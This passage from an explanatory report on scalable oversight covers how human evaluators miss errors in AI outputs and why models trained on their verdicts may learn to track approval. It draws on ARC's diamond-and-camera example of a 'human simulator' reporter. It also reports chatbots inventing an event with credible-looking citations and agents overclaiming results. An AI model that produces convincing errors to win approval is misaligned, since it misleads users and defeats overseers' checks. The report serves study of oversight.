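| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas showed a clear drop only on the overall score. The difference in how far the scores fell was statistically significant on all four measures. After the projects were done, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. An individual idea's scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. On excitement, the AI ideas that experts had liked more beforehand tended to do worse afterward.

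The written reviews suggest a reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be publishable if it showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Six AI proposals also included ambitious studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers carrying out the proposals replaced with cheaper automatic ratings. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

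This is good evidence of a systematic error among experts, because the error depended on who had written the idea and remained after averaging over many reviewers. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because the later score is still a human opinion, though a much better informed one, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The AI ideas also lost a point for novelty, which is a little odd because an experiment gives little evidence of whether an idea is new. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of the ideas' other qualities.

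In mathematics, expert evaluators have a firmer standard, because a proof is either valid or not. The First Proof project asked AI systems to prove research-level results and had two or three mathematicians referee each attempt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the project's second batch to test AI checkers, leaving out one system whose proofs had very many errors. The referees had found flaws in 13 of the remaining 16 proofs. Several referees often reported the same error, which is some evidence that the errors were real. With so few correct proofs, even the easy-task evaluator from the worked example would be wrong in about a third of her approvals.

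*IMProofBench* (2025) also has specialists grade the models' proofs, in this case the people who wrote its research-level problems. They found logical errors in 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. These results show that recent models' proofs often contain errors, but they don't measure how often an expert would miss them. The mathematicians' verdicts are the gold labels, so a flaw that all of them overlooked isn't counted as an error.

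*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of AI-written proofs from easier mathematics. Human judges with suitable training graded the proofs, often with a reference solution to compare against. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) compares people and AI models as graders of this collection and gives people a score of 90.4. If that is the percentage of correct verdicts, the judges still misjudged about one proof in ten. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, but *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that they did so for less than 3% of proofs, so they would have been wrong about three times as often as they said they were unsure.

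### Help from AI critiques

A developer can give existing evaluators better tools instead of finding better evaluators. Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries with the help of AI-written critiques. This is encouraging, but it is a result about finding flaws, not giving correct verdicts. An evaluator who finds more real flaws will approve fewer wrong answers, but she will also reject more right answers if she accepts invented flaws. We therefore can't tell from the number of flaws found whether J has gone up.

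After the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them a summary of possible problems, written by OpenAI's model o4-mini. The judges said that this made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors. To check whether the summaries were swaying them, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the summaries didn't bias the judges, but it doesn't confirm that the judges became more accurate, because agreement would also have stayed the same if the summaries had hardly affected their verdicts.

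A model's critiques are limited by its own ability, and AI graders of proofs also make mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared an AI grader with experts and found that it scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Some of its worst mistakes came from accepting sophisticated arguments that were wrong. In one case it accepted an elaborate construction although the proof never checked a property that the argument needed. It made the most errors on solutions by o3, the model it was based on, misgrading 28.9% of them, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other sources of solutions. A developer who uses a model to criticize its own answers may therefore get the least help where the model is mistaken.

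Higher agreement figures can hide such errors. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader's scores for 14 models correlated with experts' scores at 0.93 on advanced problems and 0.96 on basic ones. But these correlations compare each model's average grades, and averaging cancels out many mistakes about individual proofs. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking to make sure that individual grades are accurate, and suggests that the grader may notice subtleties that people miss.

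In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 as wrong, with a written explanation for each. Two experts with mathematical training reviewed all 29 and found that at least three were correct. The judge had marked these proofs wrong for leaving out a case that the human proof covered, but the statement to be proved didn't require that case. The experts could overrule the judge because they understood the mathematics, whereas a non-expert reading the same explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

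The experts reviewed every proof that the judge had flagged, but only 18 of the 371 that it had classed as valid proofs by a different route. People who work with AI critiques will probably also look hardest at whatever the AI has criticized. This is a sensible way to save time and catch false alarms, but it is poorly suited to finding wrong answers that the AI has also accepted.

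## How often people miss errors in long outputs

An evaluator may be able to check any single statement in a long report, but she can't check them all before her deadline, so she has to judge the whole report from a part of it. More time would help her, but it would often do little for an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to judge a physics answer.

### What a sample of claims can catch

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, one of which is wrong, and the evaluator has time to check 8. If she picks them at random and never misjudges a claim she checks, the wrong one is among her 8 with probability 8/40, so she catches the error 20% of the time. With *k* wrong claims, the chance that she finds at least one is

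$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{40-k}{8}}{\binom{40}{8}}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples of 8 that contain only correct claims.

| Wrong claims among the 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one | 20% | 36% | 50% | 69% |

If she approves every report in which she finds nothing wrong, her true positive rate is 100%. Her false positive rate on reports with a single error is 80%, which gives a J of 0.20. To catch a single error 90% of the time, she would have to check 36 of the 40 claims.

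A better model can raise the reviewer's false positive rate. If a model's flawed reports contain five errors each, she approves 31% of them. If an improved model's flawed reports contain only one error each, she approves 80%, even though she checks them the same way. Her approvals may still be more reliable, because the improved model should write fewer flawed reports. When she rejects a report with five errors, she has usually found only one, so four usually remain after the model corrects what she found.

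Extra evaluators help only if someone combines their findings sensibly. If three evaluators each check 8 random claims in a report with 40 claims and one error, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them finds the error. But a majority vote would reject the report only 10% of the time, because an evaluator who finds the error is usually outvoted by two who didn't check that claim. If the three check different claims instead, they cover 24 of the 40 and catch the error 60% of the time.

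Few people choose which claims to check at random. An experienced reviewer starts with claims that look doubtful or that would do the most harm if wrong. This catches more errors than random sampling as long as wrong claims tend to look doubtful, but fewer if they look more convincing than the correct ones.

The evaluator also has to judge the claims she hasn't checked, and she can judge those only by her impression of the text. Suppose she approves a report if she finds no error and it reads well. If 70% of both correct and flawed reports read well, her true positive rate is 70%, her false positive rate on reports with one error is 56%, and J falls to 0.14. If 90% of the flawed reports read well but only 70% of the correct ones do, her false positive rate is 72% and J is slightly below zero, because the modest difference in polish outweighs what she learned from checking.

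### Length, confidence and citations

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much such impressions influence people. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, and edited the answers where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 50 and 100 words. They asked 377 crowdworkers to choose between pairs of answers, and 20 "experts" to do the same for 200 of the pairs. The "experts" had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the subjects, which the questions didn't require.

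The study reports the results as Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The table converts some of the ratings into these shares.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats long answer with about three major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
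| Long answer with about three major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

Doubling the length of an answer helped it more with the crowdworkers than removing three major errors did. The errors were fairly obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts liked length about as much as the crowdworkers did but penalized errors far more heavily.

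Some crowdworkers may not have read the answers. They had to wait only 20 seconds before voting, and they agreed with the experts barely more often than they would have by chance. The answers were also short enough to read in full, so the experiment measures how much length and errors matter to people. Length might matter more if people were short of time.

Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it sometimes chose the long answer even after identifying errors in it. More checking doesn't help when an evaluator finds an error but gives it too little weight. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language greatly improved GPT-4's judgements of accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

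Citations can also make an answer look well supported. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers had a language model open each cited page and judge whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. On the study's scale, one more unit of either would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. People seem to have given nearly as much credit for a link to an irrelevant page as for one that supported the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

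These are correlations, and longer answers usually contain more citations of every kind, so part of the effect may be a preference for length. The labels also depend on a model's reading of the cited pages. Even so, a reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward added citations, with only a weak signal that they need to be relevant.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academic researchers judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The judges tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, and they rarely reported irrelevant material. They also merged criteria that were meant to be separate, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more depth.

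In the last round, several questions were about things that did not exist. One of Gemini's answers described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place, and cited credible sources on related topics. An evaluator who opened those links only to check that they came from respectable organizations would have found nothing wrong.

The study had three evaluators, so it can only illustrate these habits, and it doesn't report what share of errors they missed. It is also inconsistent about which chatbots it tested. Oliveira and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people trust an answer more if it includes phrases such as "I am sure" or a longer explanation, even when the longer explanation is less accurate.

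### Completeness or mere length?

A longer answer often covers more of the question, so people who prefer it aren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone who asks how to cope with stress may reasonably want six suggestions instead of three. To separate a preference for length from a preference for coverage, a study would ideally compare answers that make the same points at different lengths, and answers of the same length that make different numbers of relevant points.

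Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers preferred long flawed answers to short correct ones. The long answers had room for more advice, but much of it was wrong, so a wish for complete information can't easily justify that preference. The preference for long correct answers over short correct ones is harder to interpret, because the longer answers probably contained more useful information.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tried to separate the two statistically. They gathered 1.3 million human choices between pairs of long answers and used automatic tools to score about 5,000 of the pairs on nine qualities. They then fitted a model that uses the differences in these scores to predict which answer people chose. The higher a quality's weight in the model, the more it counted in people's choices.

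| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |

Completeness and conciseness both have positive weights, which suggests, to evaluators' credit, that people want an answer to cover the question without padding. The tiny weight on factuality may mean that people hardly notice whether an answer is accurate, or that the tool measures accuracy too poorly for its scores to predict anything. About 70% of the choices in the sample also came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, whose readers have no duty to check what they vote for. The completeness scores were assigned by a language model, which might rate long answers as complete even when they aren't.

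Knowing the subject appears to help people check whether an answer is actually complete. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology and law, to compare pairs of answers and explain their choices. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers then read 50 of these explanations alongside 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that used web pages to answer questions.

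The specialists mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The specialists based their choice on completeness 12 times and the crowdworkers 6. The crowdworkers more often based their choice on how concise or specific an answer was, which anyone can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy an answer was to understand.

The crowdworkers and specialists judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention everything. Mentioning factuality also isn't the same as catching errors. Still, these crowdworkers tended to favour short, direct answers, even incomplete ones, which is the opposite of what Wu and Aji found, so a preference for length is not universal. Both these crowdworkers and Wu and Aji's relied heavily on features they could see without checking anything.

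### Minutes or days to check

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, measured more directly how often people overlook errors. They put 517 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers by comparing them with the forum's accepted answers, documentation and other sources.

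The researchers next gave twelve programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes to rate answers to some of these questions. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. If we treat this as a false positive rate, their J was at most 0.61, which would require accepting every correct answer. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said they did so because it was comprehensive and well written.

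The participants got through about five questions each, which allowed roughly two minutes per answer. The researchers spent 216 hours labelling the 517 answers, or about 25 minutes each, including the time spent settling on categories of error. They also found that only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which show up as soon as someone runs the code. Nearly half were logic errors, where a program may run without an error message but do the wrong thing.

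The 39% is a rough figure because it is based on only about 60 ratings, from twelve people who each rated five ChatGPT answers. The 52% comes from a model that is long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but we can't tell from this study whether people would notice a larger or smaller share of those mistakes. A large change to a program would be harder to check than a forum answer, because the evaluator also has to understand the surrounding code.

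At the other extreme, some evaluators spend days on a single output. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

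The reviewers criticized hand-picked data, weak experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

So people can catch serious faults in a long technical paper if they have already spent months on its question and then take days to review it. But these papers were easier to reject than polished ones would have been, because both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. Neither paper was acceptable, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have done just as well.

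The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had the same limitation. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later described. However, it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, so an evaluator relying on such a list would still have to work out which ones mattered.

Most papers get far less attention. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers independently, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This disagreement shows that one committee's approval is a noisy measure of a paper's quality, even when the reviewers are researchers. A quarter isn't the rate at which reviewers miss errors,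 though, because some of the disagreement reflects different tastes in what is interesting.

### Splitting the work into parts

A developer can avoid sampling by dividing a long output among several people. Five evaluators who check 8 claims each will cover all 40, and if they check reliably, they will find every wrong claim. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues similarly had people judge summaries of short passages instead of whole novels. Splitting also lets a developer send the tax clauses to a tax lawyer and the engineering clauses to an engineer.

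Even a low rate of false objections adds up over many checks. If each evaluator wrongly objects to 2% of correct claims, 55% of reports with 40 claims, all correct, will get at least one objection. This is manageable, because such a report would get less than one false objection on average, and someone can recheck each one. But a developer who rejected every report with an objection would discard more than half of the fully correct ones.

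Errors that don't belong to any single claim are a more serious problem. The contract summary that left out page 171 might contain 40 statements, each accurate about the clause it describes. Five evaluators could verify all 40 and approve the summary even though it is wrong on the most important point.

Omissions appear to be common in long answers. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired experts in seven fields to mark the errors in answers to 698 questions from Reddit, in a dataset called HaluQuestQA. Each question had one answer by a person and one by GPT-4. Both kinds of answer scored well on factuality and relevance but poorly on completeness and on the usefulness of their references. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time despite its omissions, partly because the human answers had gaps too. Checking individual claims would mostly have tested accuracy, where these answers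 were already fairly strong.

People comparing two answers can miss something that both leave out. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one specialist preferred an answer that gave two causes of baldness to one that gave only one, then pointed out that both had left out genetics. She noticed the omission because she knew the subject. A less knowledgeable evaluator would need an expert's list of what a complete answer has to contain, like a lawyer's list of a contract's most important provisions.

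Evaluators can also miss a contradiction when each of them sees only one of the two claims. If five evaluators split 40 claims evenly, each sees 8 claims, which form 28 pairs. Together they see 140 of the 780 possible pairs, or 18%. If two factual claims contradict each other, at least one is false, and a reliable check against the source should find it. But two parts of an output can each be correct alone and still fail together. For example, one part of a program might return a price in euros while another expects cents, and each may do what its own description requires.

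People may miss such conflicts even when they read the whole output. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, one answer correctly stated that a UNESCO charter on AI education didn't exist, but then listed changes when addressing a question about what the charter had changed. All three evaluators had the full answer, and none reported the conflict.

A conclusion can be unjustified even when all the evidence for it is sound. If a different evaluator checked each failed experiment in the rejected research paper, all of them might rightly approve what they saw. The mistake was inferring from a handful of failures that nothing would work, and only someone who compares that conclusion with the full set of experiments can notice it.

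Splitting a long output among several evaluators works best when the parts hardly depend on each other, as with a list of separate facts. For other work, the developer also has to assign someone to check how the parts fit together. For code, automatic tests of the complete program can do some of this checking. For a contract summary or a research paper, a person has to do it, and she must either read the whole thing or trust the other evaluators' descriptions of the parts she hasn't read.

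## Why a learner with no intent to deceive may learn approval instead of correctness

Suppose a developer tries to avoid these errors by having evaluators judge only summaries of five-page contracts, which they can check line by line. She trains a model on their verdicts, then uses it on 200-page contracts. Her labels may contain hardly any mistakes, but they also include no case in which a wrong summary looks right to the evaluator, so they don't determine what the model will do in such cases.

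The model may have learned a *correctness-tracking rule*, which favours correct summaries even where evaluators would approve wrong ones, or an *approval-tracking rule*, which favours whatever evaluators would approve. Both rules favour the same summaries for every five-page contract, but only the approval-tracking rule favours the summary that omits the schedule on page 171.

### The diamond and the camera

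Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many locks, motors and other devices. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system controls them. It relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for a series of actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

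If the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, the diamond may be safe, but the actions may also have let someone swap it for a fake or put a picture in front of the lens. A person who sees only the video can't tell which happened. If there was a picture, the predictor could hardly have got the video right without taking it into account, so information about it must be somewhere in the predictor's calculations.

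The developer trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer reliably only in simple cases, so she trains the reporter on those and hopes for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that the reporter also answers correctly in complicated cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that she might end up with. The *direct translator*, which follows a correctness-tracking rule, puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The *human simulator*, which follows an approval-tracking rule, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would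 conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

| Is the diamond still there? | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training examples include no hidden theft, both reporters answer all of them correctly, so the examples don't show whether a reporter has learned to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

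The same ambiguity affects RLHF. A developer trains a reward model to predict evaluators' verdicts, so a model that learns to track approval is doing exactly what she trained it to do. Christiano and colleagues likewise point out that because people produced the reporter's training labels, imitating people is in some sense the correct way to reproduce them.

### A thousand labels

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 human labels, 50 of which are wrong for the same reason. For example, evaluators may approve every summary that gives a page number for a contract's notice period, including 50 that state the period incorrectly. A rule that tracks correctness then matches 950 labels, while a rule that tracks approval matches all 1,000, so training favours the approval rule.

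What happens if she removes the errors depends on how she does it.

| The 50 wrong labels | Correctness-tracking rule matches | Approval-tracking rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves them in | 950 | 1,000 |
| She replaces those examples with ones that evaluators judge correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She keeps the examples and corrects the labels | 1,000 | 950 |

Correcting the labels gives the best result, but it requires gold labels for the outputs that evaluators misjudge. Replacing the examples is much easier, and is roughly what a developer does when she uses only five-page contracts. Approval and correctness then fit the training data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of rule that its design and earlier training make it more likely to learn.

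Nothing in this example involves planning or deceit. A linear regression would show the same effect. If it predicted approval from a summary's accuracy and its use of page numbers, it would give both a positive weight, and nobody would suspect it of trying to fool anyone. A non-strategic learner, which just fits its training signal, can learn to favour convincing errors in the same way. (Models that reason about their grader are a separate matter, covered later.)

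We can estimate how strongly the 50 errors favour approval. A method called minimum description length adds up the bits (binary digits) it takes to write down a rule and the bits it takes to record the labels that the rule doesn't explain. The rule with the lowest total wins. Neural networks don't calculate this sum, but it is a reasonable way to weigh fit against simplicity. A rule that matches 95% of 1,000 labels leaves

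$$1000 \times \left(-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05\right) \approx 286 \text{ bits}$$

unexplained. The approval-tracking rule leaves nothing unexplained, so it wins unless it takes at least 286 more bits to write down. With a million labels and the same error rate, it wins unless it takes about 286,000 more. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse, because the evaluator's habits take no longer to describe however many verdicts she gives.

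Fifty random slips by the evaluator, such as pressing the wrong button, wouldn't favour learning approval over correctness, or the reverse. A learner could memorize which labels are wrong, but the list would take about 282 bits, nearly as many as it would save. Memorizing them also wouldn't change the learner's verdicts on new outputs, where the best prediction of the evaluator's verdict would be the correct one.

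Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to remove predictable errors. The developer could penalize an answer only if a person is sure that another answer is better. She could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the label if the person is no longer confident in it. She could also look for the few examples that most influence the reporter and recheck them.

They regard such errors as a smaller obstacle than inductive bias, because a bias towards correctness would outweigh a few of them. But it may not outweigh many. Suppose the approval-tracking rule takes 100 more bits to write down than the correctness-tracking rule. Minimum description length would favour the correctness-tracking rule despite a dozen predictable errors in 1,000 labels, but in a million labels it would do so only if there were no more than five. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar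 conclusion. If the reporter needs 10,000 examples, they consider an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 tolerable, and for a billion examples they discuss a rate of about 1 in a billion.

Those standards are hard to meet. Even the trained judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* seem to have misjudged about one proof in ten. Only the predictable part of such errors matters here, but that part would have to be tiny for the standards to be met.

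### The optimistic case

There are good reasons to think that a model might learn to track correctness anyway, at least from clean labels.

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text before training it on evaluators' verdicts. The pretrained model may already represent whether a statement is true, because that helps it predict what comes next. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites earlier studies in which researchers could sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's internal state even when the model's output was false. If so, training on evaluators' verdicts only has to connect the model's output to information it already has, and a few thousand easy examples might be enough.

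The correctness-tracking rule may also be simpler. To predict what a person would conclude, a human simulator has to include everything relevant that she knows and how she reasons from it, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. A reporter that answers only questions about diamonds would need very few definitions to translate directly, but it would need most of the person's understanding of the world to simulate her.

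The translator may also need less computation than the simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning for every question.

The errors of real evaluators make it harder to learn a rule that tracks approval. Random errors have no pattern to learn, and when errors differ between evaluators, a rule that predicts them has to be more complicated.

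Christiano and colleagues write that at first sight it seems plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. If so, careful labels on short contracts would be enough to train a model for long ones.

### Simplicity and the cost of computation

They answer the optimistic case with counterexamples, each a plausible situation in which a training method would produce the human simulator. They want a method that works however a model happens to develop, so they reject a method as soon as they find one such situation. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

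*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that a preference for simpler models may not favor the translator, which reports what the predictor knows, over the simulator, which answers as a person would. The simulator's length depends only on how people understand the world, while the translator's depends on the predictor. If the predictor calculates with atoms, the translator has to define a diamond or a person in terms of atoms. The further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, the longer these definitions get, until the translator is longer than a description of how people think.

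An example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, makes this precise. An imagined predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that move across the blocks, flicker or collide. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter.

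This objection is weaker for a contract summarizer than for the vault. A language model that has learned from human text probably has something close to the concept of a notice period, so the definition it needs is short. But the paper also notes that much of what goes on inside language models is hard to recognize, and could become harder to recognize as the models improve.

Christiano and colleagues are less confident in their reply about computation. If the training questions are easy, a person's reasoning about them is easy too, and simulating it may take less computation than searching a predictor with ten trillion variables. But the predictor has already done the difficult reasoning, so the translator doesn't have to repeat it, and this advantage may grow as predictors get larger. A developer might therefore be able to choose training questions hard enough that translating takes less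 computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues say this possibility offers much more hope than their earlier ideas, but they leave open whether it would work.

A person's belief can be settled before the facts are. A robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steal the diamond later only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, a person watching is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain that he will take it. A reporter that saves computation by answering as early as possible could answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

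The argument that the truth takes little computation to look up also assumes that the model has already computed it. This is reasonable for the predictor, which has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but less obviously true of a reward model that scores a contract summary. To assess whether the summary is correct, the reward model would have to connect the clause on page 12 with the schedule on page 171, whereas it could predict a hurried evaluator's approval just by detecting that the summary is clear and specific. On tasks that are hard to check, predicting approval may well take less computation than determining correctness.

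ARC later offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. It paid out $274,000, but there was a counterexample to every main kind of proposal described in *ELK prize results*. One kind of proposal relied on the fact that a human simulator can change its answer abruptly. Suppose a thief takes one second to put up a screen with a picture of the diamond, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. The theft has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator would still report it, but a human simulator would suddenly switch to saying that the diamond is safe.

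A developer could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. But a small change in that state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" to one of them could change whether it describes the diamond as safe or stolen. The direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly as well.

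These arguments are theoretical, and some of the situations are far-fetched, as ARC sometimes admits. They show that simplicity and low compute use don't guarantee correctness, but they give little reason to think that a particular model will fail.

### What a pretrained model already represents

Pretraining, which the optimistic case relies on heavily, gives a rule that tracks approval the same advantage as one that tracks correctness. To predict human text, a model also has to represent what people believe and how they react. Christiano and colleagues write that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway and that a reporter could plausibly reuse it. They consider this reuse almost inevitable if the developer trains the predictor and the reporter together.

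If a model already represents both what is true and what people would think, it needs only a short connection to the existing representation to report either one. The complexity of building a human simulator from scratch then matters less than how easily training can find and use each concept.

Pretraining may make either approval or correctness easier to learn. It rewards a model for predicting what someone would write, and truth helps with that only to the extent that people write true things. For a common misconception, the popular belief may be easier to find in the model than the truth. But people make many different mistakes, and when many of them agree, it is often because what they say is true. A representation of truth would then be useful across more subjects than a representation of how a contractor with half an hour and a set of guidelines would react.

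Studies that read truth from a model's internal state suggest that the information is there, but not that training on approval would use it. Lang and Forré mention that other researchers have interpreted these findings differently. The method used to obtain the readings can also have the same ambiguity as the reporter. If researchers find the signal using statements that people have labelled true or false, and people can label those statements correctly, the signal may represent "people believe this" instead of "this is true". To tell the two apart, researchers need statements that people get wrong, along with gold labels. The next section covers experiments that compare models in such cases.

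### Rules that track neither

A model may learn neither rule exactly. If correct summaries in the training set also tend to be clear and specific, a rule that favors clear, specific summaries would match most of the labels. A model that learned this rule would approve some wrong summaries that a careful evaluator would reject, and reject some correct but badly written ones that the evaluator would approve.

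A model might also learn to track correctness with exceptions. In the thousand-label example, it could match every label by judging summaries correctly except when they give a page number for the notice period. It would repeat that error on new contracts but might be right about everything else, including things that evaluators misjudge for other reasons. A model that tracked only correctness would not match the 50 erroneous labels, but matching them doesn't require imitating evaluators in general.

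To improve the labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault and deliberately try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows this is wrong and supplies the correct label. If the developer adds 20 examples like this to 1,000 clean ones, a rule that tracks correctness matches all 1,020 labels, while a rule that imitates the observer matches only 1,000.

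This excludes the observer's simulator, but a better simulator could match all 1,020. It would work out what a person would conclude after considering everything a human could think of, so it would check all 100 weaknesses and find number 9. Unlike a direct translator, it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands, such as corrupting the memory chips under conditions that look harmless to people.

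For a contract summary, though, a model that predicted what a careful lawyer would conclude after reading all 200 pages would be a very good result. It would reject the summary that leaves out page 171. It would do worse than a model that tracks correctness only on errors that no lawyer would recognize, and contracts probably contain few of those. So it matters a great deal which evaluator an approval-tracking model has learned to predict. Gold labels on some hard cases can help even if the model never learns to track correctness itself.

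One model can also mix the rules. The reporter that stops as soon as it has determined either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe tracks the truth in some cases and belief in others. The Alignment Research Center thinks that, in practice, the best model for compressing the predictor's information as much as possible would similarly translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A test on one kind of question may therefore not show how a model behaves on another.

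### Correcting for what evaluators believed

Lang and Forré propose a different way to use mistaken feedback. If a developer knew what an evaluator thought an output was, she could apply the verdict to that imagined output instead of the real one. They illustrate this with an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, she can conclude that they like grasping and reward that.

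Their theory assumes that people judge an output by adding up the value of its features. Let λᵢ(y) be how strongly feature *i* is really present in output *y*, let εᵢ(y) be how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and let Rᵢ be how much she values it. The output's true value and the rating she gives it are then

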